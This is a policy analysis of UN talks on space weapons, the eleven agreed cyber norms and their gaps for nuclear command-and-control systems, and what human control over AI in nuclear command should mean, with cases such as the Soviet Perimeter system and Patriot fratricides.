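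The United States rejects the Russian-Chinese draft treaty largely because nobody could verify it, yet it defends the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which has the same defect. This weakens the American argument. Supporters of a treaty can fairly say that a clear prohibition does some good without inspectors. American officials can answer that in 1967 both sides gave up a weapon neither much wanted, whereas the draft would cover conventional weapons that several countries want badly and could hide. How much a country could gain by cheating is a better test of a proposed ban than whether it can be verified, and for conventional weapons near early-warning satellites the gain could be large.

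### One working group instead of two

While this dispute went on, the General Assembly merged the British-backed working group on behaviour with the Russian-backed one on a treaty. Many small delegations could not have staffed both. Under decision 79/512 of December 2024, the single open-ended working group (OEWG) would draw on both of the resolutions that had created the earlier groups, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office.

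Procedural disputes kept the merged group from agreeing on an agenda or programme of work at its first session, held in Geneva from 7 to 11 April 2025 under Carlos Foradori of Argentina. West (2025), in *Open in Name Only*, identified three disputes. At least one state seemed unwilling to let the agenda mention voluntary norms. Some delegations wanted to discuss law and norms separately, which most others rejected as contrary to the purpose of the merger. Russia also said members had not agreed on how non-governmental organisations could take part.

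Russia objected to the draft agenda and would not treat the meeting as a substantive session until members had settled these points. Germany replied that the Assembly had already given the group a clear mandate. By Friday the delegations had a tentative compromise on the agenda and a plan to consult before July.

At its second session, from 21 to 25 July 2025, the group argued for only a day before starting work. It adopted its agenda and a timetable running to 2028, as Foradori told the First Committee that autumn (United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security Committee*). Samson and West (2025), in *Space Security in Geneva*, describe the compromise this required. The group now has one track for possible legal obligations and another for voluntary measures, and many subjects appear in both. This lets both camps make their case without having to choose between the two approaches.

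Observers had to obtain approval in advance and could make one statement, on the last day. One state anonymously blocked a research centre at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and the International Committee of the Red Cross was the only observer to speak. These limits matter for verification because universities, companies and foundations hold much of the public expertise on tracking.

In the substantive debate, governments disagreed sharply about the law. Russia said that interpreting the Outer Space Treaty amounted to revising it, and that this was outside the group's mandate. Britain, Austria and the Netherlands answered that states need a shared reading of key terms to avoid miscalculation. Russia and Iran also argued that commercial satellites supporting military operations could be legitimate targets. Few delegations disputed this, but several insisted that the laws of war would still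 limit such attacks.

The group had planned to meet in April and July 2026, but held its third session in July and its fourth in November. Well before either session, in October 2025, VCDNP's *Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (2025) had suggested steps that governments could take ahead of the July meeting, drawing on a workshop with officials from 18 countries. (VCDNP is the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.)

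Discussion became more specific at the third session, from 6 to 10 July 2026. The main subjects included destructive acts, self-restraint, close approaches and the protection of services civilians rely on. The Philippines also spoke about an obligation to prevent the placement of weapons, according to its space agency, PhilSA. Canada and Pakistan presented working papers at a side event. VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026) describes the event as helping to move the group from general reflections towards possible results.

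At that session, the Secure World Foundation suggested using the UN's register of satellites to mark those that are critical for civilian and humanitarian services. It also pointed to Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, under which states share information about the nature and conduct of their space activities as far as practicable. States already give the general function of each satellite they register, but Russian and American entries for military satellites tend to use stock phrases that reveal almost nothing. Fuller entries would help verification because trackers could check a satellite's behaviour against its stated function. For example, a state would need to explain why its "weather satellite" kept approaching other satellites.

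The fourth session took place in November, two months after the United States acknowledged its orbital weapons. In October, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, had told the First Committee that events had proved that voluntary rules could not stop weapons in space, but that China would welcome discussion to improve the draft treaty, according to Xinhua. Iran, China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba urged the group in a joint statement on 24 November to recommend ways of preventing deployment, the Tehran Times reported. The five say they want a ban that states can verify, so a verification system is the obvious improvement for China to offer.

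Public reports do not make clear whether the group agreed on anything at its November session. The group has until 2028 to make recommendations and four more weeks of meetings planned, so a session without an agreed text would not yet mean that it had failed.

Nuclear command systems have received little attention in this work. In July 2025, delegations cited the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit as proof that agreement is possible. Nobody mentioned Golden Dome by name, and delegates often dismissed cyber weaknesses as "Earth problems". The main topics that Samson and West list for 2026 were the destruction of space systems, civilian services, the placement of weapons and close approaches. None is specifically about early-warning satellites or the satellites that carry nuclear orders.

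A government could still raise early-warning satellites under the headings of destruction, placement or close approaches. The register might help if states used it to mark satellites that others should leave alone in a crisis. Military planners would object that an enemy could also use it to choose its first targets. That objection is weaker for the large early-warning satellites in high orbits, which rivals have already identified, than for a communications satellite whose nuclear role is secret.

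### Trials that could narrow the dispute

Governments have tested verification before agreeing on a treaty. From 1976 a group of scientific experts at the Conference on Disarmament worked out how to exchange data from seismic stations, and in 1984 it began large international trials. When negotiations on the nuclear test ban started a decade later, diplomats knew much more about which explosions a seismic network could detect. Rival powers have not run a comparable trial in space.

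Such a trial could begin with tracking. American, Chinese, Russian and commercial networks would follow the same twenty satellites for several months without seeing one another's results. The owners of a few of the satellites would manoeuvre them on dates disclosed only to a referee. The referee would then compare how many manoeuvres each network detected, how quickly it detected them, and whether the networks agreed on the distances between satellites. Close agreement would largely answer the objection that the evidence for behavioural rules is American. If the networks missed slow manoeuvres in high orbits, a rule on approaches would do little to protect early-warning satellites, and its supporters could no longer call it verifiable in those orbits.

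The closest existing work to verification is civilian. The UN committee on peaceful uses of space has had an expert group on tracking since 2025, with a mandate until 2028 and contributions from 96 experts in 40 countries. The group is drafting recommendations on round-the-clock contact points for satellite operators and better exchange of orbital data, according to WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026). It aims to prevent collisions rather than catch violations, but operators who can phone each other about a possible collision can also ask about an unexpected approach, and both uses require the same measurements.

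Inspections before launch might resolve the dispute about weapons in orbit, at least for nuclear weapons, but tracking would not. The Soviet Union proposed such inspections in 1988, with international inspectors stationed at every launch site, but the draft treaty that Russia now supports does not include them. Inspectors under New START could already use neutron detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was not nuclear.

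A trial could use the same method. Inspectors would hold a detector beside the finished satellite, watch technicians close the nose cone over it, and seal the cone until launch. The owner could cover the satellite with a sheet to hide its cameras and antennas, and a detector that found no unusual radiation would not reveal them either. A bomb made only with highly enriched uranium emits far fewer neutrons than one with plutonium, so inspectors might also have to probe the satellite with a neutron source. Owners would worry that this could harm the electronics, and the trial would show whether inspectors could do it without damage or delay.

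Delay is a real obstacle to inspecting satellites before launch. There were more than 300 orbital launch attempts in 2025, and armed forces are learning to launch at short notice. In June 2026 the company Rocket Lab launched an interceptor spacecraft for the US Space Force 17 hours after receiving the order, according to *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*. Inspectors would have to live near the launch sites, as the Soviet proposal assumed, or check satellites in storage and seal them there.

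Even a successful trial would not cover most conventional weapons, because an inspector who saw a robotic arm would learn only that it was there, not whether it was meant as a weapon. States could limit the equipment itself, for example by declaring every robotic arm and powerful transmitter, but this would apply to many commercial satellites and expose their designs.

If inspections before launch worked, treaty supporters would have a strong case for adding them to the existing nuclear ban, but a much weaker case for a general ban on weapons. Russia could offer the next satellite it sends to Cosmos 2553's orbit for inspection. It would probably ask to inspect an American satellite in return, but Schiess said on 4 November that the United States would not discuss what kind of weapons it has in orbit.

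## Do the agreed cyber norms protect nuclear command systems?

Governments have agreed on more rules for cyber operations than for weapons in space, even though outsiders can track a suspicious satellite but cannot see an intruder inside a military network. All UN member states have accepted eleven norms of behaviour that a group of experts wrote in 2015. These norms discourage attacks on power grids and hospitals, but they do little to protect nuclear command (NC3) systems, because they neither mention these systems nor rule out spying on them.

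### From expert groups to a permanent body

Russia raised information security in the General Assembly in 1998. Six groups of governmental experts (GGEs) worked on it between 2004 and 2021, and four agreed on a report. The most important is the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which contains the eleven norms. The group's experts came from 20 states, including seven of the nine with nuclear weapons (all but India and North Korea). The United States had sought the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. That December the Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report, as the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015) records.

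The next group broke up in 2017, mainly because its members disagreed over how self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations. The Assembly then set up two parallel bodies. Russia sponsored an open-ended working group (OEWG), which the United Nations' *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report* describes as a platform for all states, and the United States backed a sixth GGE. Both bodies reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and that autumn the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming their reports.

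A second OEWG, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, finished in July 2025. During negotiations on its final report, many delegations complained that the draft left out much of what they had discussed, according to Digital Watch, a service that follows internet diplomacy. They objected in particular that the draft cut back references to the laws of war but kept a minority's proposals for binding conventions. The adopted report mentions those laws only briefly. States agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent one, the Global Mechanism.

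### The Global Mechanism's first year

The Mechanism works in five-year cycles that end with a review conference. The conference can change how the Mechanism operates but cannot close it, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. In March 2026 delegates confirmed that they would take every decision by consensus, a United Nations transcript shows. Any government can therefore block a new norm on NC3. The OEWGs had the same rule, but they had a closing date, and EU Cyber Direct credits the pressure of that deadline with producing their results.

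Delegates argued first about procedure. The Mechanism's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, picked Australia and Egypt to lead one of its two thematic groups and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the other. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who wanted member states to elect or approve the leaders, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. (UNIDIR is the UN's disarmament research institute.)

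Governments also disagreed about which outside experts to admit, and a single state can keep an organisation out without giving a reason. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that states blocked 50 of the 92 applicants and that Russia alone objected to 43. According to Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), Russia considered some of them politicised, and European governments rejected some Russian applicants in turn. Security companies and researchers discover many of the intrusions that governments later blame on each other, so excluding them will make it harder for the Mechanism to judge which states are keeping the norms.

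The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. One will discuss new threats to critical infrastructure, and the other will discuss how countries can build the skills to protect it. Neither group's title mentions nuclear command, and nor does UNIDIR's list of the main concerns at the July plenary, though that list ranges from ransomware and undersea cables to disinformation. A government could still raise NC3 in the first group, which has a broad mandate to address "specific challenges", according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity dedicated thematic groups (DTGs) 2026*.

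### What the eleven norms cover

The table summarises the norms in the order of the 2015 report and adds what each could do for a nuclear command network.

| Norm | What states should do | Value for NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | Cooperate to increase stability and prevent harmful practices | Too general to rule out any particular intrusion |
| b | Consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the culprit | Discourages hasty blame in a crisis |
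| c | Not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts | Helps if an attack passes through a third country |
| d | Share information and help prosecute criminals and terrorists | Slight |
| e | Respect human rights online | None |
| f | Not damage critical infrastructure | The closest to a ban, but with large gaps |
| g | Protect their own critical infrastructure | Encourages better defences |
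| h | Help other states whose critical infrastructure is under attack, if asked | Slight, since few would ask a rival to help with a military network |
| i | Keep supply chains secure and prevent hidden functions in products | Discourages tampering with parts before delivery |
| j | Encourage people to report software flaws | Helps defenders fix flaws that spies could use |
| k | Not harm other states' cyber emergency response teams, or use their own to attack | Protects the teams, not the command network |

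Norm (f) applies to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law that intentionally damages critical infrastructure". It also covers activity that otherwise impairs such infrastructure in providing "services to the public". An attacker could find four ways around this wording:

- Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, as the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) repeats. A government could put its warning radars in that category, but rivals have not agreed to treat them that way.
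- Copying data damages nothing, so the norm does not forbid espionage.
- An attack that interrupts a system without damaging it seems to count only if the system serves the public. A lawyer could argue that early warning does, but the phrase fits electricity and water better.
- Norms do not restrict acts that international law allows. In a war, an enemy's military command network is usually a lawful target.

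Because of the last gap, the norm protects NC3 least during a conventional war between nuclear-armed states, when an attack on NC3 would be most dangerous.

Norm (k) is a better model. It specifies that states should not harm the systems of emergency response teams, regardless of what each government calls critical. It has no exception of its own for otherwise lawful acts, although the general rule that norms do not restrict lawful acts still applies. States chose these teams because everyone needs them when something goes wrong. The same argument fits early warning, since a country is safer if its rival can see that no missiles are coming. Seven nuclear-armed states accepted norm (k) in 2015, so they have no objection in principle to putting a particular kind of system off limits. The 2025 report says that states can add norms over time.

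### An implant that changes its purpose

A country could plant malicious code in the network that carries a rival's radar data to its command centre. If the code only copied files for two years, the country would break none of the eleven norms. If the rival's technicians found the code during that time, their government would have good reason for alarm but could not cite a norm against it. In a crisis, the country could update the code to hold back radar messages for ten minutes, which is longer than an American president might have to decide on a launch. The rival could invoke norm (f) only after that update, and the attacker could still answer that it had damaged nothing and that the radar was not a public service.

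Hackers have gone from watching a system to sabotaging it in this way. In the spring of 2015, hackers got into the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies through infected emails, then spent months studying the control systems. On 23 December, the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution endorsing the norms, they opened circuit breakers and cut off power to about 225,000 customers.

American agencies announced in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Because the group's choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying, the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these networks in a crisis. China denies involvement. Even if the agencies were right, the group had not yet damaged anything, so norm (f) did not clearly forbid what it had done.

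### Proposals to put NC3 off limits

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that states agree not to intrude into one another's nuclear command systems. James Acton has also argued for restraint among China, Russia and the United States. In 2021 a group of Chinese and American specialists brought together by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called for similar restraint between their two countries.

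The United States and Russia came closest to discussing such limits that year. After criminals based in Russia forced an American fuel pipeline to shut down, President Biden met President Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Biden gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack. These were the sectors that American policy already defined as critical, such as energy, water and health care. Nuclear command was not one of them, although parts of it might fall under "communications" or "government facilities".

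The two presidents also opened a dialogue on strategic stability. In September their officials set up two working groups, one on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". That title was broad enough to include cyberattacks on nuclear command, but the group had published nothing when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and Washington suspended the talks. The two governments had more success in a separate channel on cybercrime. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil and said it had acted at America's request. The episode shows that the two governments could cooperate against criminals, but it is little guide to whether they would restrain their own intelligence services.

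In September 2020, Putin suggested a wider promise that states would not be the first to strike one another with cyber weapons. That would cover sabotage of NC3, but not spying on it. Wan proposes a more modest start, in which governments discuss which actions they would regard as escalatory. Wan notes that ministries within one government may judge the same operation differently, so such discussions would be useful there too.

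A pledge on NC3 could ban only sabotage or every kind of intrusion. It could cover only networks built for nuclear forces, or also networks that nuclear and conventional forces share. The table shows how each of the four combinations would apply to two cases.

| Pledge | Spying inside a nuclear-only network | Cyberattack on a satellite link shared with conventional forces | Who would object most |
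|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage of nuclear-only systems | Allows it | Allows it | Few, as it gives up little |
| No sabotage of any system nuclear forces use | Allows it | Forbids it | Military planners |
| No intrusion into nuclear-only systems | Forbids it | Allows it | Intelligence agencies |
| No intrusion into any system nuclear forces use | Forbids it | Forbids it | Both |

The third version would be the best starting point. It would make any foreign code in a nuclear network a breach, whatever its purpose, and would not cover most conventional targets. But it would also leave out American early-warning satellites, because they serve conventional forces too. The parties could fix this by naming early-warning systems separately.

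### Objections and replies

Critics object first that nuclear and conventional forces share some systems. An officer planning to break into a communications hub may not know that it carries nuclear orders, and could violate the pledge by mistake. A government could also route ordinary military traffic through a protected network to shield that traffic from attack. Supporters can answer that the pledge need only require a state to check before it acts, and to stop if it learns that the system has a nuclear role. This would prevent some accidents, but not disputes about whether the attacker should have known, and it would not discourage states from putting more ordinary traffic on protected networks.

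Critics also warn that a list of protected networks would show an enemy where to aim. Still, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, despite fighting a war in 1999, under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. But those lists cover places such as reactors and enrichment plants, which are hard to hide, while a command network's safety may depend on secrecy. A pledge could avoid lists by describing what the protected systems do, such as detecting missile launches or carrying nuclear orders. Each party would then have to rely on the others' intelligence to recognise its protected systems, and the most secret ones would be the easiest to hit by accident.

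Military planners have a different reason to resist: they want to keep the option of attacking these systems. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme to try to make test launches fail. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, most teams with a cyber weapon against nuclear command used it once the crisis became severe. Intelligence agencies would also lose access to networks that might reveal that a rival was *not* preparing to launch.

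Supporters reply that a planner cannot count on such a weapon. The victim may find and fix the flaw the day before an attack, or may already have told its submarine captains what to do if they lose contact. This argument is good between large nuclear powers, where a failed disarming attack would be catastrophic, but less persuasive to a planner who faces a handful of North Korean missiles. Washington could address that planner's concern by offering the pledge only to China and Russia, though North Korea would then have even more reason to fear for its command system.

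The last common objection is that victims can rarely prove who broke in. Supporters could once reply that only a few governments had the skill to get into a nuclear network, but that is becoming less true. UNIDIR reports that delegations at the July 2026 plenary described AI as a tool that finds software flaws automatically and helps attackers with fewer resources. A better answer for supporters is that the pledge would restrain the state that makes it, whether or not a victim could ever prove a breach. A commander who wanted to enter a rival's warning network would have to ask a senior official to break the government's word, and some officials would refuse.

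A pledge to stay out of nuclear command systems would make finding an implant there more alarming. Without a pledge, the victim can dismiss the implant as ordinary spying, but if a rival has promised to stay out, the victim may conclude that the rival would have taken the risk only to prepare for war. Old code could cause the same alarm if its owner had forgotten about it or failed to remove it when the pledge took effect. Any agreement would therefore need a period for removing existing implants and a private way to explain any found later.

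### Have states kept the norms they have?

Critics usually say no. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, a March 2026 opinion piece, argues that decades of agreed texts have not changed how states behave. It cites fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims worldwide since 2020. It says local officials have protected some of these compounds. If so, those officials are ignoring norm (c), which says states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts using information and communications technologies.

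Norm (f) has not prevented cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in Ukraine. Western governments and security companies blamed Russia for the 2015 power cut and for another in Kyiv a year later. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive malware, later called NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware spread around the world, stopped ships from loading and forced staff at Chernobyl to measure radiation by hand. The United States put the damage at about $10 billion and held the Russian military responsible. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States also attributed the 2022 Viasat attack to Moscow. Russia denies such accusations, but together these cases are strong evidence that the norms did not restrain it in a conflict, even though it helped write them.

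Other governments have tested the norms in less destructive ways. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid as a warning. In October 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's national time, on which the country's communications and power networks depend. Neither operation is known to have damaged anything.

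Spies have also reached institutions close to nuclear weapons. In December 2020 the US Department of Energy found that hackers, whom Washington later linked to Russian intelligence, had entered its networks, including those of the agency that maintains American warheads. Hackers entered the same agency's networks in July 2025, in a campaign that Microsoft attributed to Chinese groups. The department said the first intrusion had reached only business networks and the second very few systems. Neither intrusion was an attack on NC3 or clearly broke a norm, but they make it hard to believe that intelligence services voluntarily stay out of nuclear networks.

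Counts of cyber operations are a poor measure of how often states break the agreed norms. The Council on Foreign Relations keeps a public tracker of state-sponsored operations since 2005. It has linked 34 countries to these operations and attributes 77% of them to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The tracker relies on public reports, mainly from Western companies and governments, so it probably undercounts Western operations. It also sorts incidents by type, such as espionage or sabotage, rather than by which norm, if any, they broke. Most of the 76 operations it recorded for 2019 were espionage, which the norms allow.

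Nobody has publicly documented a destructive cyberattack by one nuclear-armed state on another's NC3. That is encouraging, but the norms explain little of it because they hardly cover such an attack. Fear of the consequences and the difficulty of carrying one out are better explanations.

### What the contact directory can do in a crisis

The 2015 experts also recommended a directory of officials to call after a serious cyber incident. By 2021 states were describing such contacts as "invaluable in times of crisis", according to the PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*. The directory opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). It has since grown to more than 120 states, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact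 Directory*.

In the directory, each state may list a diplomat and a technical office, often its national computer emergency response team. Under rules the United Nations published in 2023, the directory supplies names, telephone numbers and email addresses but does not carry confidential messages, so two governments that want to exchange secrets must first agree on a channel. A government that receives a question decides whether and how to answer. Every six months UN staff send a test message, and the contacts have 48 hours to reply.

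The directory could help in the days before a missile warning, but it would be useless in the few minutes after one. Suppose India found malicious code in a military network and traced it to rented servers in Brazil. India would suspect Pakistan. If India and Brazil were both in the directory, Indian technicians could ask their Brazilian counterparts to save the server records and find out who had paid for the servers. The evidence might point to a criminal gang. Few countries have a hotline to every state whose servers an attacker might use, so a global directory gives them contacts they would otherwise lack.

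The directory would help much less between the two rivals. A diplomat listed in it is unlikely to know what the country's spies are doing, and a civilian response team has no access to a nuclear network. The victim would also have to reveal that someone had got into its command system. Washington and Moscow already have a more suitable link in their nuclear risk reduction centres.

Officials who would have to use the directory see some of these limits. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Argentina said at the July plenary that test messages are not enough and that states must trust the directory before they will use it in an emergency. Vanuatu observed at the same session that the same few officials often have to run several such channels at once, and that confidence depends on knowing what will happen when somebody calls. The UN ran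 practice exercises in March 2025, and a future one could include a suspected intrusion into a military warning network so that contacts would learn whom to alert in their own defence ministries.

### What would settle the question

Nuclear-armed governments could test whether norm (f) covers their nuclear command and early-warning systems without negotiating anything. The 2015 report already invites states to say which categories of infrastructure they consider critical. A government could add "nuclear command and early warning" to its list without naming specific networks. If its rivals publicly accepted this, the first gap in the norm would close. If they objected, it would be clear that the norm does not protect these systems.

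Better evidence on compliance would require a count of violations that both sides could accept. Researchers from China, Russia, the United States and some countries outside their rivalry could separately judge whether each of the same 50 well-documented incidents broke a norm. Close agreement would give the Mechanism's review conference, expected in 2030, a measure of compliance. Better technical evidence might help if the researchers disagreed mainly about who was responsible, but governments would need to rewrite the norms if the disagreement was about what they mean.

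The dispute over a specific NC3 pledge depends on how many intrusions it would prevent and how much more it would alarm a state that discovered one. Nobody has measured either effect, but a wargame could compare them. Some teams would have the means to enter a rival's warning network, and the organisers would tell half of them that their government had promised not to. Other teams would discover foreign code in their own network, and half of them would know that the rival had made the same promise. Governments would have good reason to make the pledge if it kept many teams out and alarmed the victims only slightly more. It would do more harm than good if it kept few out and led more of the victims to ready their missiles.

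## What does human control over nuclear weapons require?

The main limit on what a government installs in its own nuclear command network is a pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which most nuclear-armed states have now made in some form. A promise not to break into a rival's network would not cover this. No government publicly argues that a machine should decide to start a nuclear war, but governments disagree about how much of the work before and after that decision people must control.

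### Three formulas

The UN General Assembly quoted two earlier formulas alongside its own in resolution 80/23. It credited the older one to France and the United Kingdom, though the United States had joined them in making that promise.

| Source | What people must keep | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, 2024 | "Human control" | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
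| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | "Human control and oversight" | "Command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" |

All three use the verb "maintain", which implies that people already have control. A government can therefore endorse any of them without showing that it has that control.

The Western governments added "involvement", which is weaker than control. An officer who passes on a computer's warning is involved, even with no way to question it. The Assembly added "oversight", also a weaker term, which usually means supervising a system and stepping in if it goes wrong, without approving each output. The "and" in both phrases should mean that people need control as well as involvement or oversight, but a government that wanted an easier standard could read "control" as meaning only the weaker term.

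The formulas differ more in what they cover. A "decision to use nuclear weapons" is a single act, probably by one person. It does not include a decision to raise the alert level or disperse mobile missiles, although a rival may interpret either step as preparation to launch. The Western formula also covers the warning before the decision and the launch crews' actions after it, but "critical" lets each government choose which actions count, and "sovereign" implies that outsiders may not review that choice. Resolution 80/23 covers whole systems and so leaves out very little, but a government could claim to comply by putting an officer in charge of each system, even if the officer understood little about it.

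Other states have used wording from both ends of this range. India told the First Committee on 19 October 2026 that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This wording is about as narrow as the Chinese-American formula. Zimbabwe (2025) explained its vote for resolution 80/23 as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control" of the weapons themselves. Read literally, that demand would rule out every existing command system with automatic radar processing.

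### Four uses of AI

The table applies the formulas to four things that AI might do in a nuclear command system.

| Use of AI | China–US formula | Western formula | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor data | Does not cover it | Requires human involvement, if the state counts warning as critical | Requires oversight, if early warning counts as part of the system |
| Recommending options | Allows it, if a leader chooses | Requires human involvement in preparing the advice | Requires oversight |
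| Planning strikes | Does not cover it | Requires human involvement, if the state counts planning as critical | Requires oversight |
| Launching automatically after an attack has destroyed the command | Forbids it, unless switching the system on counts as the decision | Forbids it | Forbids it on most readings |

None of the formulas would ban AI from sorting sensor data, and a ban would make little sense. Computers have processed radar and satellite signals for decades because people cannot read the raw data fast enough. A well-tested model might have identified sunlight as the cause of the Soviet false alarm in 1983. Human control depends on whether officers can still see the data that the software sets aside, and none of the formulas requires that.

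Human control is harder to judge when AI advises a leader. Suppose a model analyses the warning reports and gives the president a ranked list of four responses, all of them nuclear strikes, leaving out the option of waiting. If the president picks one, the Chinese-American formula is satisfied because a human made the decision. The Western formula would also require people to help prepare the list. An adviser with two minutes to read it would meet that requirement, but might not notice the omission either.

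Strike planners mostly match warheads to targets and time their arrival so that one explosion does not destroy the next warhead. They do most of this in peacetime and have weeks to check a computer model's work, so human control is easier to keep in planning than anywhere else in the system. Control becomes difficult if a government wants new plans during a war, for instance to hit missile launchers that have just moved. The model would then choose targets from fresh intelligence, and planners would have only minutes to find its mistakes.

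Automatic launch is the only use that all three formulas come close to forbidding. The Assembly urged states to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, but a government could still argue that its system only carries out a decision its leaders made in advance.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system that approached this limit. Its engineers tested Perimeter in 1984, and it entered service the following year. Bruce Blair, who later reconstructed the American launch timeline, described it publicly in 1993. The fullest account in English is David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which relies partly on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear communications. In that account, the system worked as follows:

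1. In a crisis, leaders in Moscow switched the system on, which gave permission in advance for a launch.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the political and military leadership still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
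5. The officers could launch special rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without its officers and that the leadership rejected it, but some Russian accounts describe an automatic mode. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter was still on duty. Little is publicly known about how Russia has changed the system since the 1980s, or whether it uses AI.

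Yarynich defended the system as a protection against haste. He argued that leaders who are sure their forces will retaliate even after their own deaths do not have to launch on an uncertain warning. This argument is serious and applies to any arrangement that makes retaliation certain. But secrecy reduced the benefit, because a system cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. The system was also vulnerable because a cyberattack or technical fault that cut the links to Moscow would meet one of its conditions for launch.

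With the officers in place, Perimeter would probably comply with all three formulas, because leaders approved its use and people would have taken the last step. Yet those officers would have known almost nothing about the war beyond their instrument readings, and they would have had orders to launch if those readings met the set conditions. A rule that requires a human somewhere in the process therefore allows that human's only task to be confirming that the conditions have been met.

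Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence specialists, argued in 2019 that the United States needs an automated response system of its own because newer missiles leave a president too little time to respond. The case is weak for a country with submarines at sea, which can retaliate hours or days later. Britain handles the problem without automation by having each prime minister write a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, to be opened only if the government appears to have been destroyed. An automated system is more tempting for North Korea, which has few weapons and no comparable submarine force, and whose 2022 law already provides for an "automatic" strike.

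### Why approval may not amount to control

In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile diving at its radar, and the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later another Patriot battery destroyed an American fighter jet. A Pentagon review found that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software. The operators who shot down the Tornado had approved the launch, but they had neither the time nor the separate information to correct the computer.

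Experiments show the same habit in calmer conditions. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. Students with the computer caught 59% of the events it missed, while those without it caught 97% of the same events. Most students with the computer also followed it when it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted. Warning officers, unlike these students, train for years, but training can also mislead. In a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI trusted it too much, while those who knew nothing tended to distrust it.

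A further difficulty is that real attacks are so rare. Suppose that warning satellites record 10,000 harmless heat sources a year, and that the software mistakes one in 100,000 of them for an attack. Suppose also that it would catch 99% of real attacks, and that the chance of one in any given year is one in 1,000. Then, in an average year:

- expected false alarms: 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1
- expected true alarms: 1/1,000 × 0.99 ≈ 0.001

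Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, even though the software almost never misclassifies a harmless source. If a war raised the yearly chance of an attack to one in ten, about half the alarms would be real. An officer should therefore draw different conclusions from the same alarm in peace and in war. This requires knowing how often the software fails and what is happening in the world. Petrov drew on such knowledge in 1983.

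Human approval also cannot correct errors that the software hides. An officer can reject a false alarm, but if a model wrongly filters out the first signs of an attack, or a report that would have shown an attack to be an accident, the officer never sees that information.

Robin Geiss, who heads UNIDIR, told reporters in October 2026 that AI is entering early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance, and that as these uses accumulate it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*). Each use may leave the final decision with a person, but together they could mean that everything the person knows has passed through software.

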